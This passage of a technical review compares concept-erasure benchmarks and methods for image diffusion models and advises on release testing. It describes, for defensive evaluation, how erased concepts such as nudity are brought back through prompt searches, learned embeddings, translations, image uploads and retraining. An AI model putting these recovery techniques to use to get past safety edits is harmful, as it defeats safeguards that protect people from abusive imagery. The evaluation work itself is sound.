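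HUB also translates prompts into five other European languages, which exposes failures that English prompts miss. Concept Ablation left celebrities recognisable in 2.2% of images from English prompts and 12.8% from translated ones. With MACE, the detector flagged 35.4% of images from translated prompts for harmful content, compared with 32.2% for the unedited model, so the edit had no visible benefit in those languages. (The detector may also have reacted to damaged images, since MACE's edits for harmful content badly weakened the model's response to ordinary captions.)

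HUB also tests concepts that resemble the erased one. Before any edit, the model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten images. Erasing Pikachu, which is also yellow, reduced that to six with UCE, two with ESD and one with Receler. Ten images is a small sample, but the model also got worse at drawing lemons and yellow birds.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on this kind of damage. Its benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts, grouped by how they are related. After "cat" is erased, for example, it checks that synonyms such as "kitten" have disappeared too and that similar animals, such as tigers, have not. It also tests for distortions that a classifier would miss. On a scale learned from human ratings, where higher scores mean fewer visible flaws, the unedited model scored 87.7 in the cat test, and three edited models scored between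 72 and 75. Eleven people who compared pairs of images also preferred the unedited model's quality to UCE's.

Preserving concepts similar to the erased one can undo the erasure. When Amara and colleagues added similar animals one by one to the list of concepts to preserve, the model generated those animals better, but the erased concept gradually reappeared.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests categories and attributes. Its benchmark, SEE, has 64 prompts for each of 79 everyday objects, made by adding sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". After six methods had erased the word "vehicle", prompts for particular kinds of vehicle still produced one in 91.6% to 95.4% of images, compared with 95.7% before. An edit aimed at the name of a broad category such as violence may likewise leave its particular forms untouched.

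SEE also shows attributes moving to the wrong object. With prompts like "a blue couch and a potted plant", the unedited model gave the second object the first one's attribute about 35% of the time. After the first object was erased, this happened between 52% and 61% of the time.

The scores in these papers are for methods, and may not apply to a developer's model if the developer used other settings or targeted another concept. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a software library that runs nine metrics on an evaluator's own copy of an edited model. Its public leaderboard compares 12 methods, but only for nudity.

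| Benchmark | Concepts | Stable Diffusion version | Text inputs | Image inputs | Further training | Internal access | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | 60 styles, 20 objects | 1.5, trained on the benchmark's pictures | Names, automated search | None | Further erasures only | Not for the main tests | Other styles and objects, image quality |
| HUB | 33 celebrities, styles, characters and kinds of harmful content | 1.5 | Detailed prompts, translations, automated search | None | None | Text encoder, for the search | Similar concepts, rest of the prompt, image quality |
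| EraseBench | Over 100, mostly objects and artists | 1.4 | Names, synonyms | None | None | None | Related concepts, distortions |
| SEE | 79 objects | 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 | Names with attributes, subtypes | None | Further erasures only | Attention maps, for one analysis | Related concepts, misplaced attributes |
| *EMMA* | 206 in five domains | 1.4, and 2.1 for one method | Names, synonyms, descriptions | None | None | None | Similar and random concepts, quality, speed, social bias |
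| M-ErasureBench | 10 objects | 1.4 | Names, learned embeddings | Inverted latents | None | Weights, for some tests | Not a focus |
| eval-unlearn | Nudity, on the leaderboard | 1.4 | I2P, automated searches | None | None | Weights, for some searches | Other concepts, image quality |

HUB is the closest match for a claim about a celebrity or cartoon character, and *EMMA* adds descriptions that don't use the name. M-ErasureBench is the only one of the seven that covers image inputs, which matters for any product with an image-editing tool.

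### Why the same methods change places

Several benchmarks tested the same methods, so an evaluator can check whether their rankings agree. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector still found the erased concept. The EraseBench figures are for prompts that name the concept.

| Benchmark and concepts | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUB, celebrities | 62.8 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
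| HUB, characters | 68.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| HUB, styles | 63.8 | 9.8 | 36.3 | 19.6 | 3.8 |
| HUB, harmful content | 64.7 | 34.3 | 60.3 | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| EraseBench, objects | 86.5 | 24.5 | 41.8 | 15.6 | 8.1 |
| EraseBench, styles | 72.3 | 15.1 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 8.7 |
| SEE, objects with attributes | 92.7 | 32.8 | 30.0 | 28.7 | – |

Receler has the lowest rate in every row where it appears, except for celebrities. UCE's rank varies the most. It is the best of the four methods on celebrities and the worst on styles and harmful content, where it had almost no effect. This is consistent with how UCE works, because it edits specific words. A celebrity usually goes by one name, while a prompt can describe violence with hundreds of words. Whether UCE beats ESD can therefore depend entirely on which concepts are tested.

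Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Moon and colleagues compared the prompts for harmful content in their benchmark, HUB, with those in I2P. Selective Amnesia ranked second of seven methods on HUB's prompts, where it cut the rate of flagged images from 64.7% to 32.7%. It ranked fifth on I2P, where the rate fell from 33.9% to 25.7%. UCE ranked last on both, and on I2P 35.6% of its images were flagged, slightly more than the unedited model's 33.9%.

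The disagreement over objects is harder to explain. ESD clearly beats UCE in EraseBench but narrowly loses to it in SEE, and UCE also does better on the plain prompts in M-ErasureBench. The detector is probably not the reason, because Saha and colleagues repeated their count with four detectors and UCE beat ESD every time. The difference may come from the settings. Where a method needs a replacement for the erased concept, Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt, while Saha and colleagues kept each method's defaults. It is also somewhat unclear how SEE handled ESD, because Saha and colleagues write in their limitations paragraph that they leave out methods based on fine-tuning, but their tables include ESD and AdvUnlearn.

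Detector errors matter most when rates are low. For styles, HUB uses a vision-language model that sees three of the unedited model's images for the same prompt and judges whether the new image shows the same style. In a separate check on five art movements, it recognised the right style 82.5% of the time and raised a false alarm 4.7% of the time. If those rates also hold for HUB's ten artists, Receler's 3.8% could consist entirely of false alarms, and UCE's true rate would be

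(0.363 − 0.047) / (0.825 − 0.047) ≈ 41%

So the gap between the two methods is real, but a difference of two or three points between good methods would mean little.

The benchmarks' results are more consistent on side effects. UCE preserved other concepts best on average in HUB, EraseBench and SEE, but how well it preserved them varied. In EraseBench, the model's accuracy on objects that look like the erased one fell only from 85.0% to 82.7%. In SEE, accuracy on concepts outside the erased set fell from 92.2% to 66.9%, perhaps because SEE's prompts include unusual combinations such as a wooden car.

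### What a combined score hides

EraseBench combines three measurements into one score. E is the percentage of images that still show the concept when the prompt names it, G is the same for synonyms, and S is the percentage of related concepts that the model still draws correctly. The score is their harmonic mean, with the first two reversed so that higher is better:

score = 3 / [1/(100 − E) + 1/(100 − G) + 1/S]

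For artists' styles, ESD has E = 15.1, G = 61.9 and S = 40.3, which gives 47.7. AdvUnlearn has 14.5, 37.4 and 27.4, which gives 46.8, though the paper prints 47.75. The combined scores are nearly equal, but they don't show how the methods fail. ESD still produced the style in most images when the prompt used a synonym or paraphrase. AdvUnlearn blocked more of those images but ruined the styles of most related artists. A developer worried about a lawsuit from one painter would therefore choose AdvUnlearn, while a company selling an art tool would choose ESD.

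The combined score can also reverse a ranking. For explicit and other sensitive concepts, UCE scores higher than Receler on EraseBench in two of three groups (62.6 to 56.3, and 76.1 to 74.9), although HUB found that UCE barely reduces harmful content. The main text of the EraseBench paper gives only the combined score for these concepts, so readers can't tell whether UCE suppressed them better or did less damage to neighbouring concepts. The results for ordinary concepts make the second more likely.

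Averages over categories have the same weakness. In HUB, an average of 25.0% of UCE's images still show the erased concept. That average describes none of the four categories well, because the rates are 0.1% for celebrities, 3.4% for characters, 36.3% for styles and 60.3% for harmful content.

HUB ranks methods by averaging nine ranks. Only three of these measure suppression of the concept (under ordinary prompts, translated prompts and the automated search). Five measure image quality, alignment with the prompt or damage to similar concepts, and one measures computing time. UCE comes first with an average rank of 2.8, even though it is sixth of seven at suppressing the concept. If the unedited model were included, it would come last on all three measures of suppression, but its average rank, calculated from HUB's figures, would be 3.9. That would put it second of eight, behind UCE at 3.2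 and just ahead of Receler at 4.0. Because a model with nothing removed would place so high, the ranking can't support a claim that a method has erased a concept.

Moon and colleagues conclude that no method does well on everything, and they publish all the separate results. An evaluator should use these to compare the edited and unedited models' rates in the category closest to the concept in question before considering any average.

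### What the two surveys conclude

Two surveys published in 2025 classify concept-erasure methods differently. Kim and Qi sort 26 methods by whether a developer makes the edit by fine-tuning, by a formula, or by intervening while the model runs. Within each group, they list the parts of the model that change. Xie and colleagues, who cover work up to May 2025, classify each method by the part of the model it acts on, its optimisation strategy, and whether it targets a single explicit concept or several.

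The part of the model that a method edits is the most useful of these for judging a claim of erasure, because it shows which parts were left unchanged. The type of calculation is less informative and can mislead. For instance, Kim and Qi place MACE among the formula methods, although it also trains an add-on for each concept.

Neither survey offers a firm standard for complete erasure. Kim and Qi define success only as suppression, meaning that a prompt containing the erased concept must not produce an image typical of it. They write that ESD ensures that erased concepts "remain irrecoverable", but their section on robustness describes several ways of recovering them. That section covers searches for prompts, embeddings and latents, but not concepts that return after ordinary further training. Their "Erasure Success Rate" is confusingly named, because it is the share of images in which a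 classifier still finds the erased concept, so a lower rate is better.

Xie and colleagues are more open about the limits. They describe concept erasure as suppression and distinguish it from removing the influence of training data. Yet they present erasure as a way to "reliably remove unsafe content" from what a model can generate, a much stronger claim. They assume that concepts occupy at least partly separate regions of the model's internal representations, so an edit can change one without changing the others. The bananas that disappeared along with Pikachu suggest that this separation is often poor.

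The surveys add little evidence of their own. Kim and Qi report no new experiments. Xie and colleagues promise a comparison of methods but describe it as qualitative, so it can help readers choose a method to try but won't give rates to compare with HUB's or *EMMA*'s. When a developer cites either survey in support of a method, an evaluator should check the evidence in the original papers. Mansi and colleagues still used Kim and Qi's three groups to organise their library in September 2026.

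### Tests that are missing everywhere

All seven benchmarks in the table use versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, although Mansi and colleagues plan to add SDXL. A developer who has edited a newer model would have to run a benchmark's prompts and detectors on both the edited and unedited versions.

Harmful content gets the least coverage, although it is the main reason for erasing concepts. UnlearnCanvas, SEE and M-ErasureBench include none. HUB includes three harmful concepts but detects them all with Q16, which flags inappropriate images in general. So after an edit to remove nudity, HUB could count a bloody image of fully clothed people as a failure. EMMA covers seven harmful categories but detects them with the same imperfect tools.

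No benchmark in the table trains the edited model on harmless pictures to see whether the concept comes back, and none tries to restore the concept by changing activations. UnlearnCanvas and SEE do erase several concepts one after another, and Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one at a time suppressed it better than erasing them all at once.

The most useful addition would be a comparison with a model that never learned the concept, and UnlearnCanvas could supply one with modest extra work. It already trains Stable Diffusion on 60 styles before erasing one, so a tester could train a second copy on the same pictures, leaving out those in one style. Stable Diffusion must not have learned that style in its original training, which rules out Van Gogh.

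## Making erasure more thorough, and what it costs

To make an edit more likely to survive probing, a developer can probe the model during training. For example, if learned embeddings bring a concept back, the developer can search for such embeddings while editing the model and train it to resist them. Most of these methods lower the recovery rate, but they also tend to damage concepts that resemble the erased one. An edit trained against one kind of input may still fail on another.

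### Training against inputs that revive a concept

Adversarial training for erasure alternates between two steps. In the first, the weights stay fixed while a program looks for an input c* that makes the edited model behave as the base model does when prompted with the concept:

c* = the input c that minimises ‖e_edited(z, t, c) − e_base(z, t, concept)‖²

The second step keeps the input c* fixed and changes the weights so that the model predicts the erasure target for c*. In the earlier ESD example, the base model predicted 0.8 for one number in the latent when given the concept's name, and the training target was −0.4. After ordinary training, the edited model might predict −0.4 for the name but still predict 0.75 for some odd string of words. The search finds that string, its squared error of (0.75 + 0.4)² ≈ 1.32 enters the loss, and training lowers the prediction. The program then searches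 again, because the new weights may fail on a different input.

AdvUnlearn, from 2024, adds this procedure to ESD by replacing the concept's name in ESD's loss with the prompt that the search found, as *AEGIS* explains. STEREO, from 2025, has one stage that looks for inputs that recover the concept and another that changes the weights to suppress what the search found (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026, *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*). STEREO searches among embeddings, which can be any list of numbers, whereas a prompt can produce only the embeddings of real text.

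Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alongside their own method, PARSE. The first four columns below show recovery rates in per cent, and the last two show the CLIP score on ordinary captions after each erasure, where higher is better.

| Method | Nudity: prompt search | Nudity: learned embedding | Garbage truck: prompt search | Garbage truck: learned embedding | CLIP score, nudity erased | CLIP score, truck erased |
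|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.2 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| ESD | 44.2 | 86.1 | 40.0 | 93.8 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 5.4 | 67.7 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 28.2 | 30.9 |
| STEREO | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| PARSE | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 31.3 | 31.3 |

AdvUnlearn resists the prompt search almost completely, but learned embeddings bring the garbage truck back nearly as often as in the unedited model. STEREO resists both attacks. Training against prompts leaves most embeddings uncovered, because most embeddings correspond to no prompt. Every prompt does correspond to some embedding, so training against embeddings should also cover prompts. Lu and colleagues' tests with unfinished pictures showed that STEREO's protection also has limits.

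AdvUnlearn does much worse in *AEGIS*, where the same prompt search recovers nudity in 64.8% of cases. In that comparison, every method edited the denoiser, while AdvUnlearn's main version edits the text encoder. If Saha and colleagues used the main version, their 5.4% figure is for a model whose denoiser never changed, which could explain much of the gap.

### Erasing a group of related words

Part of the weakness comes from erasing a single word. *AEGIS* compared the base model's noise estimates for several related words with those of an ESD model. Erasing "nudity" greatly changed the estimates for that word and for "naked", but hardly changed those for "sexual" and "erotic", so the model still had other ways to produce similar images.

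The AEGIS method therefore learns an embedding that should lie near the centre of the whole group. It adjusts the embedding until the base model's response to it resembles both the base model's response to the concept's name and the edited model's current response. ESD's formula then uses this embedding in place of the name:

target = e(empty) − n × [e(learned) − e(empty)]

Changing only this target reduced recovery under the prompt search from 76.1% to 26.1% for ESD and from 64.8% to 5.6% for AdvUnlearn. The learned target therefore works better than the name, though it may not lie at the centre of the concept.

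AEGIS also limits how far the weights move from their original values. When an erasure step would push them further away, the method removes some or all of the outward part of the step and keeps the rest. For example, if a step would move the weights three units sideways and one unit outward, the full correction leaves only the three units sideways. The method needs no pictures or prompts of the concepts to be preserved.

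The next table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of a reference set, so lower is better. The CLIP scores are multiplied by 100 to match the previous table.

| Method | First white-box search | Second white-box search | Black-box search | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 | 31.1 |
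| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 | 29.0 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 | 28.7 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 | 28.6 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 | 30.3 |

SalUn resists all three searches well, but its FID doubles, so some of that resistance probably comes from a general loss of image quality. STEREO's recovery rate is three times higher under one white-box search than under the other, which is a good reason to run more than one. AEGIS has the lowest recovery rates and loses the least image quality of the robust methods, but some of its leads are small. The percentages fit a test of 142 prompts, so the gap between SalUn and AEGIS in the second column is four prompts.

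Keeping the weights close to their old values helps preserve other concepts, but Siddiqui and his co-authors' results for classifiers suggest that it may also make the erasure easier to undo by retraining.

### Expanding the erased directions

PARSE tries to separate a concept from its neighbours before erasing it. It ranks every token in the text encoder's vocabulary by how closely the token's effect on the denoiser matches the concept's, comparing e(token) − e(empty) with e(concept) − e(empty). High-ranking tokens whose pictures consistently show the concept go on an erase list, and all the others go on a retain list.

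PARSE then edits the values in cross-attention, which carry a word's content into the picture. It takes the directions on the erase list, subtracts whatever they share with the retain list, and removes what is left. Suppose three numbers stand for "truck", "garbage" and "tow", with "garbage truck" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "tow truck" at (0.8, 0, 0.6). Removing the whole "garbage truck" direction would also cut the first number of "tow truck" from 0.8 to about 0.29. PARSE removes only the part of that direction that doesn't overlap with "tow truck". This leaves "tow truck" unchanged and turns "garbage truck" into (0.51, 0, 0.38), a weaker version of "tow truck".

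This rule would erase nothing if applied literally to a real model. The retain list averages about 40,000 tokens, while each CLIP embedding has only 768 numbers, so the retained directions would normally span the whole space. PARSE presumably keeps only the most important directions.

After the first edit, PARSE searches for learned embeddings that still produce the concept and adds the strongest to the erased directions, in up to five rounds. The learned-embedding test in the first table uses the same kind of search, so PARSE's low rates there partly reflect training against that kind of search. But the extra rounds also helped against searches that PARSE had not used. They reduced how often nudity returned from about 27% of cases to 5.4% under the white-box prompt search, and from about 20% to 2.7% under a black-box one.

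Like UCE, PARSE does not change the layers that process only the image. All the attacks in Saha and colleagues' main comparison go through the text input, so a model could resist all of them and still complete a partial image of a garbage truck.

### Auditing-aware unlearning

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, criticise robust methods for editing too little of the model. Many of these methods edit the cross-attention keys and values, which make up only 2.23% of the denoiser's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their own method, AVCE, also edits the self-attention layers.

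AVCE begins with ten searches for embeddings that still evoke the concept, and combines the results into a single "anchor" embedding. A formula much like UCE's then rewrites cross-attention at that anchor. For self-attention, AVCE finds the patches where the concept's name changes the picture, records the typical pattern of activations there, and shrinks the layers' response to it:

W_new = W (I + κΣ)⁻¹

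Σ measures the pattern's strength in each direction, and κ is set to 1. If the strength in some direction is 9, the response along it falls to 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, while directions at right angles to it keep their full response. Finally, 500 rounds of fine-tuning alternate between the two kinds of layer.

The audit in AVCE's name is the test from *Unlearning or Concealment?*, in which the edited model finishes a partly noised picture of the concept with an empty prompt. AVCE does not train on the audit's scores. Its losses compare noise estimates, and one of them trains the self-attention layers to respond to the concept's name as they would to an empty prompt. None directly penalises the model for finishing a partly noised picture of a church when the prompt is empty. A good audit result is therefore better evidence of erasure than it would be if AVCE had trained on the test.

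Another loss term seems to work against the erasure. It penalizes the difference between the edited model's output and the output it would give with its original cross-attention weights. Training could minimize this term, as printed, by restoring those weights.

When ten objects were erased at once from SDXL, AVCE scored 0.18 on concept confidence, which measures how strongly a classifier still recognises the concept. STEREO, the next best method, scored 0.62. The paper gives no score for the unedited model, so we don't know how much each method lowered it. Deng and colleagues define the other score, concept retrieval, as similarity to the original picture of the concept, yet they count a high score as successful removal. By their definition, AVCE's score of 0.82 would mean that its pictures resemble the erased concept more than any other method's do. Until they explain this contradiction,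 only the confidence score supports their claim.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased objects, in per cent, with ordinary prompts and under a black-box prompt search.

| Method | SDXL: prompts | SDXL: search | SDXL: FID | Flux: prompts | Flux: search | Flux: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 87.2 | 99.2 | 11.9 | 89.5 | 99.5 | 11.1 |
| ESD | 77.8 | 84.7 | 13.9 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 13.0 |
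| UCE | 0 | – | 37.4 | 77.4 | 84.3 | 14.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3 | 69.7 | 15.4 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 14.4 |
| STEREO | 72.2 | 68.2 | 15.0 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 14.2 |
| AVCE | 8.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 13.9 |

AVCE did far better than the other methods, but they hardly worked in this test. STEREO's model still drew the objects in 72.2% of images from ordinary prompts, so its high rate under the search doesn't reveal knowledge that ordinary prompts had missed. These figures give little support to the paper's argument that robust methods block prompts while leaving the concept in the model.

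The results for nudity on SDXL are more reliable. NudeNet's detections of genitals, buttocks and female breasts on I2P fell from 238 to 29 with AVCE, compared with 71 for AdvUnlearn, so the result doesn't depend on detections of armpits or feet.

AVCE's gains also hold under three prompt searches. Two are white-box, and one of these looks for inputs that reproduce the base model's noise estimates, much as AVCE's own search does. The third, a black-box search, is a more independent test, and recovery under it was 14.5% for objects and 11.8% for nudity. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test retraining or attacks designed around the anchor. They also report no results for textual inversion, extra noise or changed activations.

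### What SCORE's guarantee covers

Test results can only cover the tests that someone has run, so a mathematical guarantee would be valuable. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, claim to provide one with a method called SCORE. It trains the image model against a discriminator, a classifier that looks at an image and guesses whether the prompt contained the concept. The image model tries to make this guess impossible:

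P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0)

X is the image, and C is 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. When the two sides are equal, the image carries no information about C.

A model that drew a church in 5% of its pictures, whatever the prompt, would satisfy this condition perfectly, so meeting it doesn't show that the concept is missing from the images. Fu and colleagues also argue that no rewording can recover the concept once the condition holds, but the condition concerns averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always produces a church and the rest never do, both among prompts that mention churches and among those that don't. Both averages are 1%, so the condition holds, but anyone who finds one of those prompts gets a church every time.

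The proof that training reaches this condition assumes the best possible discriminator at every step, but SCORE uses an ordinary network with limited training. Even if that network does no better than chance, a stronger one might still detect the concept. The paper offers a statistical bound to cover this gap, but that type of bound only limits how much a network's error on a sample can differ from its error on new images. It doesn't measure how close the network is to the best possible discriminator.

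The bound on leakage is wrong as printed. It limits the information an image carries about C to log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the best discriminator's error rate. At e = 0.45, which is close to guessing, the formula gives 2.3 nats, but a yes-or-no fact can carry at most 0.69 nats (1 bit). At e = 0.5, where the leakage should be zero, the bound is infinite. A standard result would work better. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the leakage is at most 1 − 2e bits, which is 0.1 bits at e = 0.45. But this bound also depends on the error rate of the best possible discriminator, which nobody can measure directly.

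Even a correct version would assume that the user changes only the prompt. It would not cover a user who supplies a learned embedding or half a picture, alters the activations, or retrains the weights.

SCORE's results are good evidence of suppression. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a detector found the erased concept in 0.4% of images with SCORE, compared with 2.4% with MACE. Adversarial rewordings brought the concept back 2.3% of the time with SCORE and 25.7% with MACE. But Fu and colleagues concede that unusual paraphrases may still bring back traces of an erased concept, which a working guarantee would rule out.

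### Why related concepts suffer

The same paper argues that complete erasure must reduce quality, and reduces it more when the concept overlaps with others. It only sketches the proof and doesn't specify the constants, so the theorem doesn't show how large the loss is, and measurements are more informative.

Saha and colleagues found that erasing nudity with AdvUnlearn lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions by 3.1 points, while erasing garbage trucks lowered it by 0.4. With STEREO, the score fell by 1.5 points for nudity and 0.8 for garbage trucks. Images of nudity share skin, limbs and poses with other pictures of people, and many everyday captions describe people. Erasure that weakens those features will therefore make the model worse at a large share of ordinary prompts.

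After several methods in the same comparison erased garbage trucks, the models could no longer draw a tow truck. An average over ordinary captions can hide this damage, because a garbage truck shares its features mainly with other vehicles, which few captions mention. Chatthee and colleagues find that existing methods can preserve broad, everyday content, but that erasing Barack Obama may still damage pictures of Will Smith, because both depend on the model's general representation of a man or a celebrity. In EraseBench and in Lu and colleagues' tests, robust methods also heavily damaged other concepts.

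To limit this damage, Chatthee and colleagues set bounds on the edit instead of pushing the concept as far away as possible. Their method works on the keys and values in cross-attention and uses two limits. One requires the concept's new representation to differ enough from its old one. The other requires it to stay reasonably similar to a broader term, such as "person":

similarity(new concept, broader term) / similarity(old concept, broader term) ≥ m

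Chatthee and colleagues set m to 0.4, so an edited concept must keep at least 40% of its original similarity to its broader term. If "Barack Obama" originally had a similarity of 0.5 to "person", the edited version must keep at least 0.2. Because m is a ratio, a concept that was never very close to its broader term doesn't have to move closer. They report a better balance than earlier methods for celebrities, styles and copyrighted characters, but for nudity their method only matches an existing one. They developed it to replace the erasure stage in systems like STEREO, which would still need their own search for inputs that revive the concept.

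PARSE appears to avoid the trade-off, since it lost only 0.1 points of CLIP score in both cases. This is partly because it separates the directions it erases from those it retains. In an ablation on nudity, turning off that protection raised FID from 14.2 to 15.2 and barely changed resistance. But PARSE also edits less of the model than AVCE does, so its small loss may partly reflect a shallow edit. Only tests that bypass the text could show how much.

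### Filtering the training data

Removing unwanted pictures before training should leave nothing to erase, but the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 GPU-hours to train. By comparison, Saha and colleagues report that PARSE needs under five hours on eight processors to index the vocabulary once, then about 11 minutes per concept. Some users also protested because filtering had removed nude images they wanted.

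Despite this expense, the filtered model produced more nudity on ordinary prompts than an edited one. In Gandikota and colleagues' test on I2P, the filtered version 2.0 produced 48% fewer images with nudity than version 1.4, while editing version 1.4 with ESD-u cut the number by 83%. The comparison is rough because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder.

One reason is that filters miss some images. Ren and colleagues checked a sample of their carefully filtered collection and still found art, at a rate that implies roughly 63,000 such images in the full collection. A web-scale collection is far larger, and a filter with the same miss rate would leave proportionally more.

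A model might also assemble a missing concept from permitted parts, most plausibly when the concept consists mainly of familiar things in a new arrangement. A model that has learned bodies from pictures of swimmers and skin from close-up portraits has much of what it needs to depict nudity, and one that can draw people, weapons and red paint has many of the parts of a violent scene. A particular person's face is much harder to assemble, because having learned other faces doesn't supply the details that make this one recognisable. Artistic styles fall in between. Ren and colleagues' model learned to imitate a painter from as few as nine pictures, so it must already have had most of what the style required.

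The existing evidence doesn't show whether models assemble a removed concept from permitted images or learn it from images that the filter missed. Version 2.0's nudity could come from either or both. CommonCanvas's version of Mickey Mouse probably leaked in through holiday photographs. A clean test would be to remove every picture of one easily recognised thing, such as a zebra, from the training data and check whether the model could still draw it from a description.

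A developer can erase only concepts that someone has listed. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that individually harmless concepts can combine into harmful images, more often in models that follow prompts well. It also found that concept erasure did not protect against combinations it had not covered.

Filtering still has an advantage for open-weight models. Someone who undoes an edit gets back a model that had learned the concept in full, whereas a filtered model has no such earlier version. This advantage is smaller if an unfiltered model is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 was when version 2.0 came out. Filtering also doesn't prevent people from adding the concept by further training.

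### Erasure in Flux and other newer models

Methods tuned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 transferred badly to Flux and SDXL in tests by Deng and colleagues. On Flux, every method except AVCE left the erased objects recognisable in more than 75% of images. On SDXL, UCE reached a recovery rate of zero only by severely degrading the model, raising its FID from 11.9 to 37.4 and lowering its CLIP score from 31.6 to 22.3.

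This may exaggerate the problem. UCE had erased 100 artists from an older Stable Diffusion with little loss of quality, so its collapse after ten objects could as easily come from unsuitable settings as from a weakness in the method. Adapting these methods to Flux also requires many choices. Flux processes words and image patches together in the same attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention to rewrite. Deng and colleagues describe their own edits in terms of the older denoiser and don't explain how they adapted AVCE or the competing methods to Flux.

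Other work shows that suppression on Flux is possible. Lee and colleagues did it by replacing the text encoder, and in a small test by Shi and colleagues, an edit made a dog breed appear much less often. Chatthee and colleagues report that their bounded edit works on Flux, although their main comparison with other methods uses Stable Diffusion 1.4.

EraseAnything, a method from late 2024, was designed for rectified flow transformers, the model family that includes Flux. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, it left the concept detectable in 1.8% of images, but that figure is for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and doesn't show how well the method works on the models it was designed for. Fu and colleagues say they also tested SCORE on Flux, but their main results table covers only version 1.5 and their other two tables don't name a model.

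AVCE therefore has the most detailed Flux results of these methods. It reduces image quality about as much on Flux as on SDXL, with FID rising from 11.1 to 13.9 on Flux, but it erases less thoroughly. The objects remained recognisable in 16.3% of Flux images from ordinary prompts, twice the rate on SDXL, and the concept confidence score was 0.29, compared with 0.18 on SDXL.

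## Which tests a release decision needs

A developer who has tested an edited model still has to decide which failures matter for the planned release. A method that needs the model's weights to recover the concept is little threat to a hosted service that keeps them private, but it can undo the edit in an open-weight release within minutes.

### Tests for each kind of access

Each row of this table adds to the tests in the rows above it.

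| Release | What users control | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, text only | Prompts, and sometimes settings such as the seed | Names, synonyms, descriptions, translations, black-box prompt searches |
| Hosted, with image uploads | Starting pictures, reference pictures and masks | Edits of a picture, masked pictures, combinations of several pictures, repeated edits |
| Hosted, with custom training | Training pictures | All of the above, repeated after training on harmless and on related pictures |
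| Open weights | Everything | All of the above with filters off, learned embeddings, extra noise, changed activations, retraining on the concept |

For a text-only service, the developer should run the written prompts twice, once on the edited model alone and once on the complete service. The first run measures the edit's effect, and the second shows how often users will see the concept. If the original model is public, outsiders can study it in detail, so the developer should assume that they know more than an ordinary user of the service.

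Users can get around the prompt by uploading an image, and in Lu and colleagues' tests, starting images often brought erased concepts back. The most serious risk is that someone uploads a photograph of a real person and asks for a sexual version. The usual nudity tests don't measure this risk, because they start from text and count nudity regardless of who the image shows.

A company that offers custom training can screen the pictures that customers upload, which should stop most attempts to teach the erased concept again. But screening can't prevent resurgence, because training on harmless pictures can also bring the concept back. The company therefore needs to test its model after typical customer training. Because it still holds the weights, it can also test each customised version and filter the images it generates.

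A developer that releases a model's weights loses all of these controls, so only results obtained with the filters off count. Retraining matters most because many users download the weights to do it. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the Flux models, published its newest open-weight image model on 15 October 2026. According to *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), one of the model's two versions is meant for fine-tuning, popular tools supported LoRA training on the day of release, and a compressed build runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory.

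### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough when the provider controls everything between the user and the model and can react when harmful content gets through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes such a service. A language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which can judge both text and pictures, checks all the generator's inputs and then the finished image. OpenAI also filters explicit material from its training data, but gives no figures for how well the filtering works.

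The card does give figures for the complete service. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted three outcomes. The table shows each outcome as a percentage for the version called Sunburst.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
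| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0 |

For the other version, Flare, unsafe images got through on 1.41% of all prompts and 1.04% of sexual ones.

Only one sexual prompt in ten led to a safe image, so almost all the protection in that category came from blocking. Because OpenAI can block a request before the generator runs, the figures are good evidence of how the service behaves but almost none of what the model would draw without the filters. OpenAI doesn't claim in the card that it has erased any concept, so it doesn't need to show that the model lacks one.

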